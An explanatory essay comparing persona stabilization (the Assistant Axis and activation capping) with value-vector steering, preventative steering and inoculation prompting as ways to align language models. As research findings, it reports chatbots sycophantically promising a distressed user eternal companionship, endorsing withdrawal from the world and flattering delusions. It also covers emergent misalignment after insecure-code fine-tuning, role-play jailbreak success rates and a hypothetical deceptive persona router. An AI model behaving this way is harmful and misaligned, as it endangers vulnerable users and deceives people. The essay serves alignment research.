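# Stabilizing an assistant persona versus editing value concepts as ways to align language models

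## Two places to intervene in a language model

A large language model is trained to continue text, and a chat product presents the continuation as the words of one helpful character. Researchers who want the model to behave safely can try to keep it in that character. They can also find its internal representations of things people care about, such as honesty or another person's welfare, and change how strongly those representations affect what it writes. The two strategies use much the same arithmetic on the model's internal numbers, but they assume different causes of bad behavior.

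*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which it matters why the model failed. The model was Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a chat model whose weights anyone can download and inspect. A stand-in played a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. The model offered itself as someone who would always listen. When the user talked of going off-grid, it promised to walk there with them, and when the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, it replied "I will be with you forever". It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. The user had not used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

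Lu and colleagues treat the episode as persona drift, a slide away from the model's usual character during a conversation. Their remedy is to restore that character and let it deal with the user, using activation capping to push the model's internal state back whenever it strays too far. Someone else could read the same transcript and conclude that the user's welfare had too little influence on the model compared with the pull to agree. That person would look for the model's internal representation of concern for people and strengthen it, whatever character the model was playing.

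The second remedy has to specify what "concern" means. The model's replies in that conversation already contained plenty of warm acknowledgement of the user's feelings, and more might well have made things worse. They lacked concern for how the user's life would go, which is a different concept and possibly a harder one to find.

### How a chat model gets its character

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. Because many different people wrote that text, predicting it well means predicting what a physicist, a con artist, or a grieving parent would write next. A pre-trained model can therefore write in many voices, and pre-training does not particularly favor a helpful one.

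Post-training teaches the model to play a helpful character, the Assistant persona, by default. Developers lay out a conversation as a script with parts for the user and the "Assistant", and the model fills in the Assistant's lines. They fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of texts, in this case curated conversations. They usually add reinforcement learning that rewards the kind of reply people prefer, and sometimes also train the model to follow a written specification of good conduct.

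In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on this picture a general account in which pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training elicits one of them and refines it. In the version of the essay posted to a forum, *The persona selection model*, they add that they are unsure how fully this explains assistants' behaviour. In *assistant axis*, Anthropic's companion post to the work on drift, the researchers admit that the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is, since its personality also depends on countless associations in the training data. So even if the account is complete, a developer who holds a model in its Assistant character is relying on a character that nobody has completely described.

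### Activations and directions

A model processes text through a stack of layers. Qwen 3 32B has 64 of them. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In most current models, this list is a running total called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model used in many of the experiments below, has 3,584 numbers per token.

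If we treat those 3,584 numbers as coordinates, every activation is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A direction, or vector, is a line through that space along which some property of the text or the speaker varies. The linear representation hypothesis holds that such lines exist for interesting properties. This is an empirical claim, and it has held up well for many concepts. It is less clear whether it holds for something as large as a character, and Lu and colleagues say the assumption is probably flawed for the Assistant persona.

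The standard way to find a direction is almost disappointingly simple. Collect responses that have the property (set $A$) and responses that lack it (set $B$), record the activation $a(r)$ for each response $r$, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{r \in A} a(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{r \in B} a(r)$$

This is the difference of means. Everything the two sets share, such as grammar or answering questions, should cancel, leaving the property. Both strategies start with this calculation but differ in the sets they compare.

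To locate the character, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. They used five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 240 questions for each role, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. A second model judged whether each response took on the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. They averaged the activations for each role, and also for the model's responses to the same questions in its default mode. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average of the fully played roles.

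In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) made two vectors for each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include benevolence and power. They took 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chat models, generated responses, and had another model sort the responses by whether they expressed a given value. The value vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups. One vector came from responses generated without special instructions, and the other from responses generated under a system prompt that told the model to hold the value.

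Several papers study concern for people. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, defines empathy as the willingness to drop a requested task to meet a human need, and compares text written under instructions to prioritize human wellbeing with text written under instructions to prioritize efficiency. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, start from replies to people seeking support and divide empathy into acknowledging a feeling, showing an understanding of the situation, and asking the person to say more. They build a vector for each by subtracting the average of 100 low-empathy examples from the average of 100 high-empathy examples.

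These are quite different things to call empathy, and some would probably serve the user in the opening case better than others. A difference of means cannot separate them, because it captures whatever distinguishes the two sets, whether or not the researcher intended it. Cadile warns that the vector from the efficiency contrast might track the absence of task focus more than the presence of care. The same caution applies to the Assistant Axis, which combines tone, profession, the habit of identifying as an AI and whatever else separates the default character from an average of other characters, such as ghosts and editors.

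### Reading a direction and writing to it

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of 3,584. The average activation is (4, 6) across replies that show concern for the user and (1, 2) across replies that show none. Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

Partway through a new reply, the model's activation is $h = (2, 1)$. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ measures how far $h$ extends in the direction of $v$. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$. The average concerned reply projects to 7.2 and the average unconcerned one to 2.2, so this reply is at the unconcerned end.

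A probe is a direction used as a detector in this way. With a cut-off of 4.7, halfway between the averages, the probe would flag the new reply. Researchers can also train a probe, typically by logistic regression, to find the direction that best sorts the labelled examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of means depends only on the two averages, while a trained probe takes every example into account and can therefore separate the sets better. If the first of the two numbers varied widely within each set, a trained probe would give more weight to the second.

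To change the model's behaviour, one writes to the activation instead of reading it. Steering by addition replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 3$ the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and its projection rises from 2.0 to 5.0, just past the cut-off. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. The model then carries on computing from the altered numbers, usually at every token it writes.

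Ablation removes the direction altogether, by subtracting the activation's own projection:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here that gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto $v$ is zero. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the component at every token and in every layer, so that later layers can't write it back in. Even the unconcerned replies in the example average 2.2, though, so a projection of zero isn't neutral, and ablation has moved the activation to a value that is not typical of either set of replies.

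Different papers report strengths on different scales. Cadile scales the vector to length 1 before adding it and uses values of $\alpha$ up to 20, whereas Han and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means and settle on 4 for one model. Comparing the two strengths requires knowing the length of the raw vector.

A direction that detects a concept well may not steer the model well. Researchers do use one direction for both jobs, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common recipe whose output can either classify by projection or control by addition. But a probe can succeed by detecting a side effect of concern, such as a phrase that usually accompanies it, and adding more of that side effect may not change how the model acts. Cadile therefore treats detection and steering as separate questions.

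### When training itself changes the character

Drift ends with the conversation, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour more lastingly. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The same code did not have this effect when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to use in teaching.

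That last control suggests that the model learned something about who was writing the code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI searched for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The feature that pushed the original model most strongly toward misalignment responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". They argue that it represents a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues call this a leading account of emergent misalignment. If it is right, emergent misalignment is a problem of character and falls under the first strategy. Betley and colleagues hypothesize more loosely that shared internal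 features drive many kinds of harm, which leaves open the possibility that a value concept changed.

### Sorting the interventions

Developers can intervene while the model runs, which leaves its weights unchanged, or during training, which changes them permanently. Either kind of intervention can target the assistant persona or value concepts, which gives four groups.

| Acts on | While the model runs | During training |
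|---|---|---|
| Character | Adding the Assistant Axis; activation capping (Lu and colleagues). Subtracting the vector of an unwanted trait | Preventative steering. Inoculation prompting |
| Value concept | Adding or ablating a value vector (Han and colleagues; Cadile) | Ablating a chosen concept throughout fine-tuning |

One method in the training column is preventative steering, which adds the vector of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that the weights need not learn the trait, and removes it afterwards. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the older method of subtracting the vector while the model runs. Another method, inoculation prompting, openly asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model shows it less when nobody asks for it. Vetter and colleagues list inoculation prompting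 among the proposed defences against emergent misalignment, along with concept ablation during fine-tuning. Retargeting the search, a more ambitious proposal that belongs in the lower row, would point a model's internal goal-seeking process at a chosen concept.

The rows of the table are less distinct than they look. Honesty, for example, is both a character trait and something people value. One of the two recipes that Han and colleagues use has the model respond under a profile of someone who holds the value, which is hard to distinguish from asking it to play a role.

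### What would decide between them

That blur matters for the comparison because editing value concepts depends on a value direction meaning the same thing whichever character the model is playing. A researcher might extract a direction for concern while the model is in its Assistant character, but Qwen had left that character by the time it was promising to be with the user forever. The same direction might no longer represent concern there, or strengthening it might no longer change the replies. If so, editing values may work only after someone has stabilized the persona.

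Both strategies also have to work in ordinary use. Researchers mostly build their vectors from short exchanges, often in English, while people talk to models for hours in many languages and use them as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Under those conditions, either intervention might weaken or have unintended effects. With either one, pushing on one direction can also disturb whatever else the model represents nearby, including its knowledge, fluency and readiness to refuse dangerous requests.

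The hardest question for the first strategy is whether it only shifts the problem to the persona's values. When a lonely user wants to cut everyone off, even a perfectly stable Assistant will respond according to whatever values post-training gave it, and stability will preserve those values even if they are poor.

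## The case for holding the model in its assistant character

People who favour stabilizing the assistant persona see a chat model as a network that can play many characters, such as a physicist, a con artist or a helpful assistant. On this view, whether "the model" is honest or kind depends on which character is speaking. Developers have already put a great deal of work into the assistant character. If they can keep the model in that character, they keep the results of that work, including traits that nobody could have written down as a list of values.

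### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues argue this at length in their account of persona selection. They treat post-training as evidence about the Assistant. In their view, the model draws on the people and machines in its pre-training text to fill in whatever that evidence leaves open.

On this account, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would write that reply to that prompt. Characters who plausibly would gain weight, and the others lose it. In the strictest version, fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule:

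$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Here $c$ is a character, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the reply in the training example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 99% of its weight to a modern writer and 1% to a nineteenth-century one. The modern writer would use an obsolete bird name 0.1% of the time, and the nineteenth-century writer 50% of the time. A single example with such a name then raises the nineteenth-century writer's weight from 1% to about 83%.

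Marks and colleagues cite a model that, after fine-tuning on archaic bird names, stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. Bird names carry no information about the number of states. The model had picked up the period along with the vocabulary, and it stated facts from that period even on an unrelated subject.

*A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas as bundles of traits that go together in the pre-training text. This correlation makes a character worth keeping. If candid, patient people are also usually reluctant to help with crimes, then holding the model in that character preserves all three traits, and the developer doesn't need a separate vector for each.

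Some of the supporting evidence comes from models' behavior. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It's hard to see why any developer would have trained it to say that, but a human shopkeeper might well say it. Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pre-trained model usually still work on the post-trained version, which suggests that post-training preserves most of the model's internal representations. Minder and colleagues (2025), whom Marks and colleagues cite, found that under 1% of the features they examined were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pre-training may simply be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overcount them.

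How much a developer gains by stabilizing the Assistant depends on how much of the system's behavior the Assistant's traits explain. If they explain all of it, the developer can align the system by giving that one character safe intentions and keeping the model in that character. Marks and colleagues compare such a network to an operating system that runs characters but has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, nicknamed the "shoggoth", the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and might take it off.

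They also describe an intermediate possibility, a router, which is a simple learned rule for picking a character to suit the situation. A router could mislead users without any character lying. Suppose post-training rewards a model for denying all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to respond to the subject by switching to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who sincerely denies knowing about those Games.

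One of their experiments counts against the purest operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin flip, with heads assigned to a task the Assistant likes and tails to one it dislikes. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across variants of the test, the pre-trained version typically gave each outcome about half the probability. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. That could mean the network has preferences of its own, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over when the model writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues don't think the existing evidence decides between these views. They expect that much heavier post-training could make their account less complete, although they hadn't noticed its predictions getting worse during 2025, when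 post-training grew substantially.

### From 275 roles to one axis

The persona selection model does not specify where the Assistant lies among the other characters or how easily a model leaves that character. Lu and colleagues tried to measure both in three open-weight chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with the role-play responses for 275 roles described earlier. Different characters should answer the 240 questions differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The judging model separated responses that fully took on a role from those in which the tested model played along but still called itself an AI. For each role, the researchers averaged the two kinds separately and kept any group with at least ten responses, so a role like "robot" could produce two vectors. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors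 per model.

They then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors, treating each one as a point in the space of activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the points are most spread out, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Relatively few components covered most of the variation between characters. Four were enough for 70% of it in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

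The first component was much the same in all three models. It ran from roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant to roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components were less similar. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings, such as a hive or a swarm, to individuals, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic characters.

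The analysis used only the role vectors. Lu and colleagues then placed the models' default responses on the same components. On the first component, the default was almost at the edge, 0.03 of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine, it was somewhere in the middle, at least 0.27 from either end. This is better evidence than the Assistant Axis alone could provide, because the axis points towards the Assistant by construction, while nothing guaranteed that the first component would.

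The main direction depends on the list of roles, though. A language model helped write that list, which includes many analysts and supernatural beings. A list of only office workers might well have had a different main direction. The researchers say that their list is probably incomplete.

The axis and the first component point in similar but not identical directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the axis in other models because the first component isn't guaranteed to always have this meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly pick out Assistant-like characters.

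The axis also seems fairly insensitive to exactly how it is built. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs.

### What happens when researchers push along it

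To test whether the axis influences which character speaks, Lu and colleagues added multiples of it to the models' activations. They had the models play 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" The models would normally play these roles while still identifying as AIs, but shifting the activations away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt the role's identity fully. For example, Qwen playing an economist normally answered a question about its origins by naming the Alibaba laboratory that built it, but after the shift it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger shifts often produced a mystical, theatrical style, whatever the role.

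Steering the models toward the assistant character made them harder to misuse. The test used 1,100 prompts from a dataset by Shah and colleagues (2023) that ask a model to play someone who would willingly help with a harmful request. These prompts worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same harmful questions without a character worked between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. That gap may be the best single piece of evidence for the strategy, because only the character changed.

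Steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate considerably. The models tended to give a harmless answer to roughly the same question rather than refuse outright. Some of the published examples look more like misunderstanding than good judgment. When the steered Qwen was asked, in character as a criminal, how to choose targets, it gave bland advice about recruiting staff. That reply is safe enough, but it doesn't show that the model recognized anything wrong with the question.

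The persona selection model implies that much of this structure should exist before post-training, and Lu and colleagues looked for it there. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the pre-trained versions, and had those models complete openings such as "My job is to". Adding the axis made the completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The Assistant thus appears to inherit much from helpful human professionals, with its identity as an AI added later.

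They also compared role vectors in the two versions of Gemma and found a similarity above 0.99 for every role. However, both versions were processing the same text, which the chat version had written. The result therefore shows that pre-trained Gemma represents those characters in nearly the same way as the chat version, but not that it would play them the same way.

### Which conversations move the model

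Nobody tried to trick Qwen in this report's opening example, and Lu and colleagues wanted to know how often ordinary conversations move a model away from its assistant character. They had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the users in separate runs, so that the result would not depend on any one of them. The simulated users wanted help with code, help with writing, something like therapy, or a philosophical discussion about AI. For each domain, the researchers wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The model under test had no system prompt. At each turn, they averaged its activations and projected the average onto the axis.

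The models stayed close to the Assistant persona throughout coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. In therapy and philosophy conversations, all three models moved well away from the persona, whichever model played the user.

The data suggest that the model's position on the axis depends on the latest user message more than on a gradual slide from turn to turn, as the word "drift" implies. Lu and colleagues converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used a regression to predict the model's position in its next reply. The latest message accounted for much of the variation in position, with an $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction, but very little of the change from one reply to the next, with an $R^2$ of 0.10.

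The model's position seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message. Painful personal disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience went with low positions, while requests for a checklist or a technical explanation went with high ones. The position can still shift gradually over a conversation, because people choose each message in response to the last reply. For example, a user who has just been promised eternal companionship will probably not ask for a checklist next.

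This is mildly encouraging for stabilizing a model, since it suggests that the model can always return to the Assistant character fairly easily. It also means that one message can end the good behaviour of the previous ten, so a safeguard that checks the model only at the start of a conversation would miss most of the behaviour that matters.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Leaving the Assistant character would matter much less if the other characters were equally safe, so Lu and colleagues tested whether they are. They put a model into one of the 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question and recorded its position on the axis. On the next turn, they asked for something harmful. They used ten opening questions per role, for a total of 2,750 openings, and paired each with 440 different harmful requests.

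The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant, the more often it went on to give harmful answers. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, which means position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Still, models whose first reply was at the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers afterwards, while those far away only sometimes did.

A character's position on the axis measures how much the character resembles the Assistant, but it is a poor measure of whether the character is good. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers.

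Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. Someone who favours stabilization can accept this and still point out that developers have tested the Assistant extensively and the angel character hardly at all. A model might also claim to be an angel but behave like something else, and there may be no reliable way to tell during a conversation. If so, it is reasonable to pull the model back from every unfamiliar character, even if that means losing some harmless ones. Novelists and people who enjoy role-play would lose the most. The argument also depends on the Assistant's own values being good, which is questioned in a later section.

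### How activation capping works

Steering adds the same push to every token, including those where the model is already behaving as it should. Anthropic says it looked for a lighter method because steering could harm the model's abilities. Activation capping sets a minimum for an activation's projection onto the axis, and raises the projection to that minimum only when it falls below.

The formula follows from asking for the smallest change that will do this. Let $v$ be the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $h$ the activation and $\tau$ the minimum. Moving sideways, at right angles to $v$, would not affect the projection, so the shortest correction is some multiple $c$ of $v$ itself. Adding $cv$ to $h$ raises the projection by exactly $c$, because $v \cdot v = 1$. The projection needs to rise by $\tau - h \cdot v$ if it is too low and by nothing otherwise, which gives

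$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

In the earlier two-number example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ now stand for the Assistant Axis, with activation $h = (1, 0)$ and minimum projection $\tau = 1$. The projection of $h$ is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, which is 0.4 below the minimum. The formula therefore adds $0.4v = (0.24, 0.32)$, making the new activation $(1.24, 0.32)$. Its projection is $1.24 \times 0.6 + 0.32 \times 0.8 = 1$, which meets the minimum.

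The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to $v$. The old activation had a component of 0.8 along it, and the new one has the same component, $1.24 \times 0.8 - 0.32 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. This step therefore preserves whatever the model was representing in that direction, perhaps the topic of the conversation. An activation of (2, 1), whose projection onto $v$ is 2, would not change, whereas steering with a strength of 0.4 would have raised its projection to 2.4.

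"Capping" is a slightly confusing name for the method that Lu and colleagues apply to the Assistant Axis, since most people think of a cap as a maximum. The method raises projections that are below a threshold. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "floor" for that operation and "cap" for one that lowers projections above a threshold.

Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped several neighbouring layers together, each with its own version of the axis. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They applied the cap at every token. This matters because a model stores information computed at each token and retrieves it for later predictions, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*. If the cap had acted only on the newest token, the model could still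 have drawn on stored information from the rest of a drifted conversation.

### Choosing the minimum

To set $\tau$, Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 earlier responses onto the axis, some from the default Assistant and many from other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as values for $\tau$. The 25th gave the best balance of safety and ability, and was also close to the average for Assistant responses.

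They regard this as reassuring because it places the minimum at a typical value for the Assistant. But it also means the cap must alter a good deal of ordinary behaviour. If the minimum is close to the average of normal Assistant responses, and those responses are spread fairly evenly around their average, nearly half of them fall below it.

Anthropic says the method intervenes only when activations move outside the normal range, leaving most behaviour untouched. That fits poorly with a minimum near the middle of that range. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's average default state was above the published minimum in English, so the cap would leave an average English response alone, but it would raise the average default state in each of the 30 other languages they tested. Even in English, the cap would push a response that is slightly less Assistant-like than usual towards the Assistant.

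Capping at this level need not harm the model. The push is only as large as the shortfall, so a response just under the minimum barely changes, and the benchmark results below suggest that the model still performs well. The cap makes frequent, mostly small corrections during normal use, and it would need a lower minimum to act only in emergencies.

### Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the 1,100 role-play prompts by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary of the same work. Both figures are relative reductions. Without capping, the prompts worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working.

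Lu and colleagues tested the models on four standard benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for school mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might harm "soft skills" in particular. They found no loss of performance at the best settings, and some settings slightly improved some scores.

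The main weakness is that the researchers used the same prompts to choose the settings and to produce the headline figures. They tried many combinations of percentile, depth and number of layers, plotted the fall in harmful answers against the change in test scores, and picked the best trade-off. They then tested that choice on a few long conversations, but they don't report holding back any role-play prompts for a final check.

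With 1,100 prompts, chance alone would shift a measured rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Choosing the best-scoring of several dozen settings might therefore exaggerate the fall by a few points, but it couldn't produce a fall this large by itself. The bigger uncertainty is whether the cap would stop other kinds of attack. All 1,100 prompts give the model a willing character to play, which a cap on an axis of characters should be good at stopping. An attack that leaves the model in its Assistant role and persuades it that the request is legitimate might get past the cap completely.

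### Replaying conversations with the cap on

The conversations are closer to what originally worried the researchers. Lu and colleagues held each conversation with the ordinary model, then sent the same user messages with the cap switched on.

In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a dealer in illegal financial information. Without the cap, the model's position dropped at once and it started giving unethical help. The position then recovered without intervention, as the user happened to ask a series of ordinary how-to questions. When the user then asked about getting a false passport, the model refused in about half of the repeated runs. With the cap on, Qwen refused the harmful requests or steered them towards legal alternatives. It still accepted the role, so the cap evidently does not prevent role-play altogether.

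In another conversation, the user became convinced that they were awakening a conscious mind in Qwen. The uncapped model hedged carefully at first, but when the user later mentioned that their family was worried, it assured them that they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. The capped model stayed measured about AI consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Lu and colleagues were troubled that the uncapped model seemed to be agreeing in order to please, though they did not want it to flatly deny that an AI could have experiences.

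The cap also improved the conversation from the start of this report, in which Qwen promised to be with an isolated user forever. The capped model still offered emotional support, but it pointed the user towards other people. Uncapped Llama ended up endorsing the wish of a user who had become attached to it to leave the world behind. When capped, it recognized the user's messages as signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with others. The researchers consider these replies clearly better than the originals, but don't present them as the right way to handle someone at risk.

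Replaying fixed user messages makes the comparison clean, because only the cap differs, but it also makes the conversations a little artificial. The user's later messages were replies to a model that had been encouraging them, and they stayed the same even when the capped model had said something quite different. A real person might have calmed down sooner, or might have become frustrated with the more guarded replies and pushed harder. The researchers report that the mismatch didn't badly disrupt the conversations. However, the few examples were chosen because the uncapped model had failed, so they show that capping can help in such cases but not how often it would.

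### What the experiments leave open

Lu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They tested only open-weight models well below frontier capability. None used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and none reasoned at length before answering, because the researchers had switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Many widely used systems now do one or both. The Assistant might have a different form in them, and long private reasoning gives a model more room to move away from its character before the user sees any output.

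The users in the drift experiments were also language models. People checked that the transcripts seemed natural, but a simulated person in distress may escalate more steadily or more articulately than a real one. Language models did most of the grading. For harmful answers, the judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples, which is enough to detect a drop of more than half in the rate of such answers, but judging whether a reply sounds like the Assistant is a vaguer task.

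The researchers also suspect that the model's weights encode parts of the Assistant that never show up clearly in its activations. The axis would not measure those parts, so a cap could not restore them. The cap also has to run at every token of every conversation, and the researchers say that making this practical in real products is an open problem. They suggest that developers might instead build in stability during training.

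## Keeping the character stable during training

Building stability into the weights is difficult because fine-tuning can also damage the character, as Betley and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem with a deliberately nasty dataset. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting the person and isolating them from anyone who might disagree. A model trained on 4,681 such answers has to change to predict them well, and the easiest change may be to become a crueller character in general.

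Preventative steering is meant to let a model train on cruel examples without becoming crueler itself. The developer adds a cruelty vector during training and removes it afterward, which ideally removes most of the cruelty too. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses instructions such as "Prioritize cruelty in your answers" instead of a vector.

### Supplying the trait from outside

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced preventative steering, and Grant and colleagues follow their recipe. A model answers questions chosen to bring out the trait, once under instructions to be an evil assistant and once under instructions to be a helpful one. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep the pairs in which only the evil instructions produced an evil answer. The vector $v$ is the difference of means between the evil answers and the helpful ones. During fine-tuning, they replace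 the activation $h$ at one layer with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \varepsilon v$$

at every token, where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. The vector stays fixed while the weights change.

A toy case with a single number shows why this might work. Let $h$ now be the amount of the trait that the model produces by itself, starting at 1, and suppose that the training text calls for a total of 3. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, is

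$$L = \frac{(h + \varepsilon - 3)^2}{2}$$

Training moves $h$ in the direction that lowers the loss, so the push on $h$ is $-dL/dh = 3 - h - \varepsilon$, which equals $2 - \varepsilon$ at $h = 1$.

| Strength $\varepsilon$ | Push on $h$ at the start | Loss at the start | Where $h$ settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (raises the trait) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 (lowers the trait) | 2 | −1 |

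Without steering, the model learns the trait. At a strength of 2, the vector supplies exactly as much of the trait as the model needs to fit the text, so training leaves the weights unchanged. At 4, it supplies too much, so training pushes the model's own contribution below its starting level, where it stays after the developer removes the vector. The measurements below show that real models follow this pattern in several respects, but that it does not fully explain how the method works.

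### How much cruelty gets through

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the cruel data and asked it 20 open-ended questions, ten times each. A judging model scored every answer for "evil" from 0 to 100. The average was 91.7 with no defence, 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting. On a milder version of the data, both methods cut the average from 34.3 to 2 or less.

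The steered model's answers averaged about 33 but varied a great deal in how unpleasant they were, and about 30% scored 50 or more. Stronger settings protect the model much better. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 9 lowered the average to 2.8, and using one fixed inoculation prompt instead of drawing from a set of three lowered it to 1.7.

The researchers did not use those settings by default because they also prevent a model from learning harmless habits. To test this, they rewrote the cruel answers in capital letters and measured how much a model trained on them used capitals. Capitals made up 99.4% of the letters written by an undefended model, 50.8% with steering at the default strength, 54.8% with the set of three prompts, and 2.4% with the single prompt. Developers fine-tune a model to teach it something, so a defence that blocks nearly everything in the data is not much better than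 skipping the training.

This also means that the similar scores of 33.3 and 31.6 don't show that the two methods are equally good in general. Grant and colleagues chose the strengths so that both methods reduced the use of capital letters by about the same amount. When they applied the same rule to Llama 3.1 8B, inoculation prompting cut the "evil" score from 90.9 to 0.9, but steering cut it only to 55.8.

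Other researchers have found inoculation prompting more selective. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals. When Grant and colleagues tried this with their own training recipe, the model lost both habits. With Tan and colleagues' recipe, on answers translated into Spanish, it kept 98% of the capitals and none of the Spanish. One important difference between the recipes was whether the loss covered every token or only the replies. Such training details determined whether the method suppressed only the Spanish or the capitals as well.

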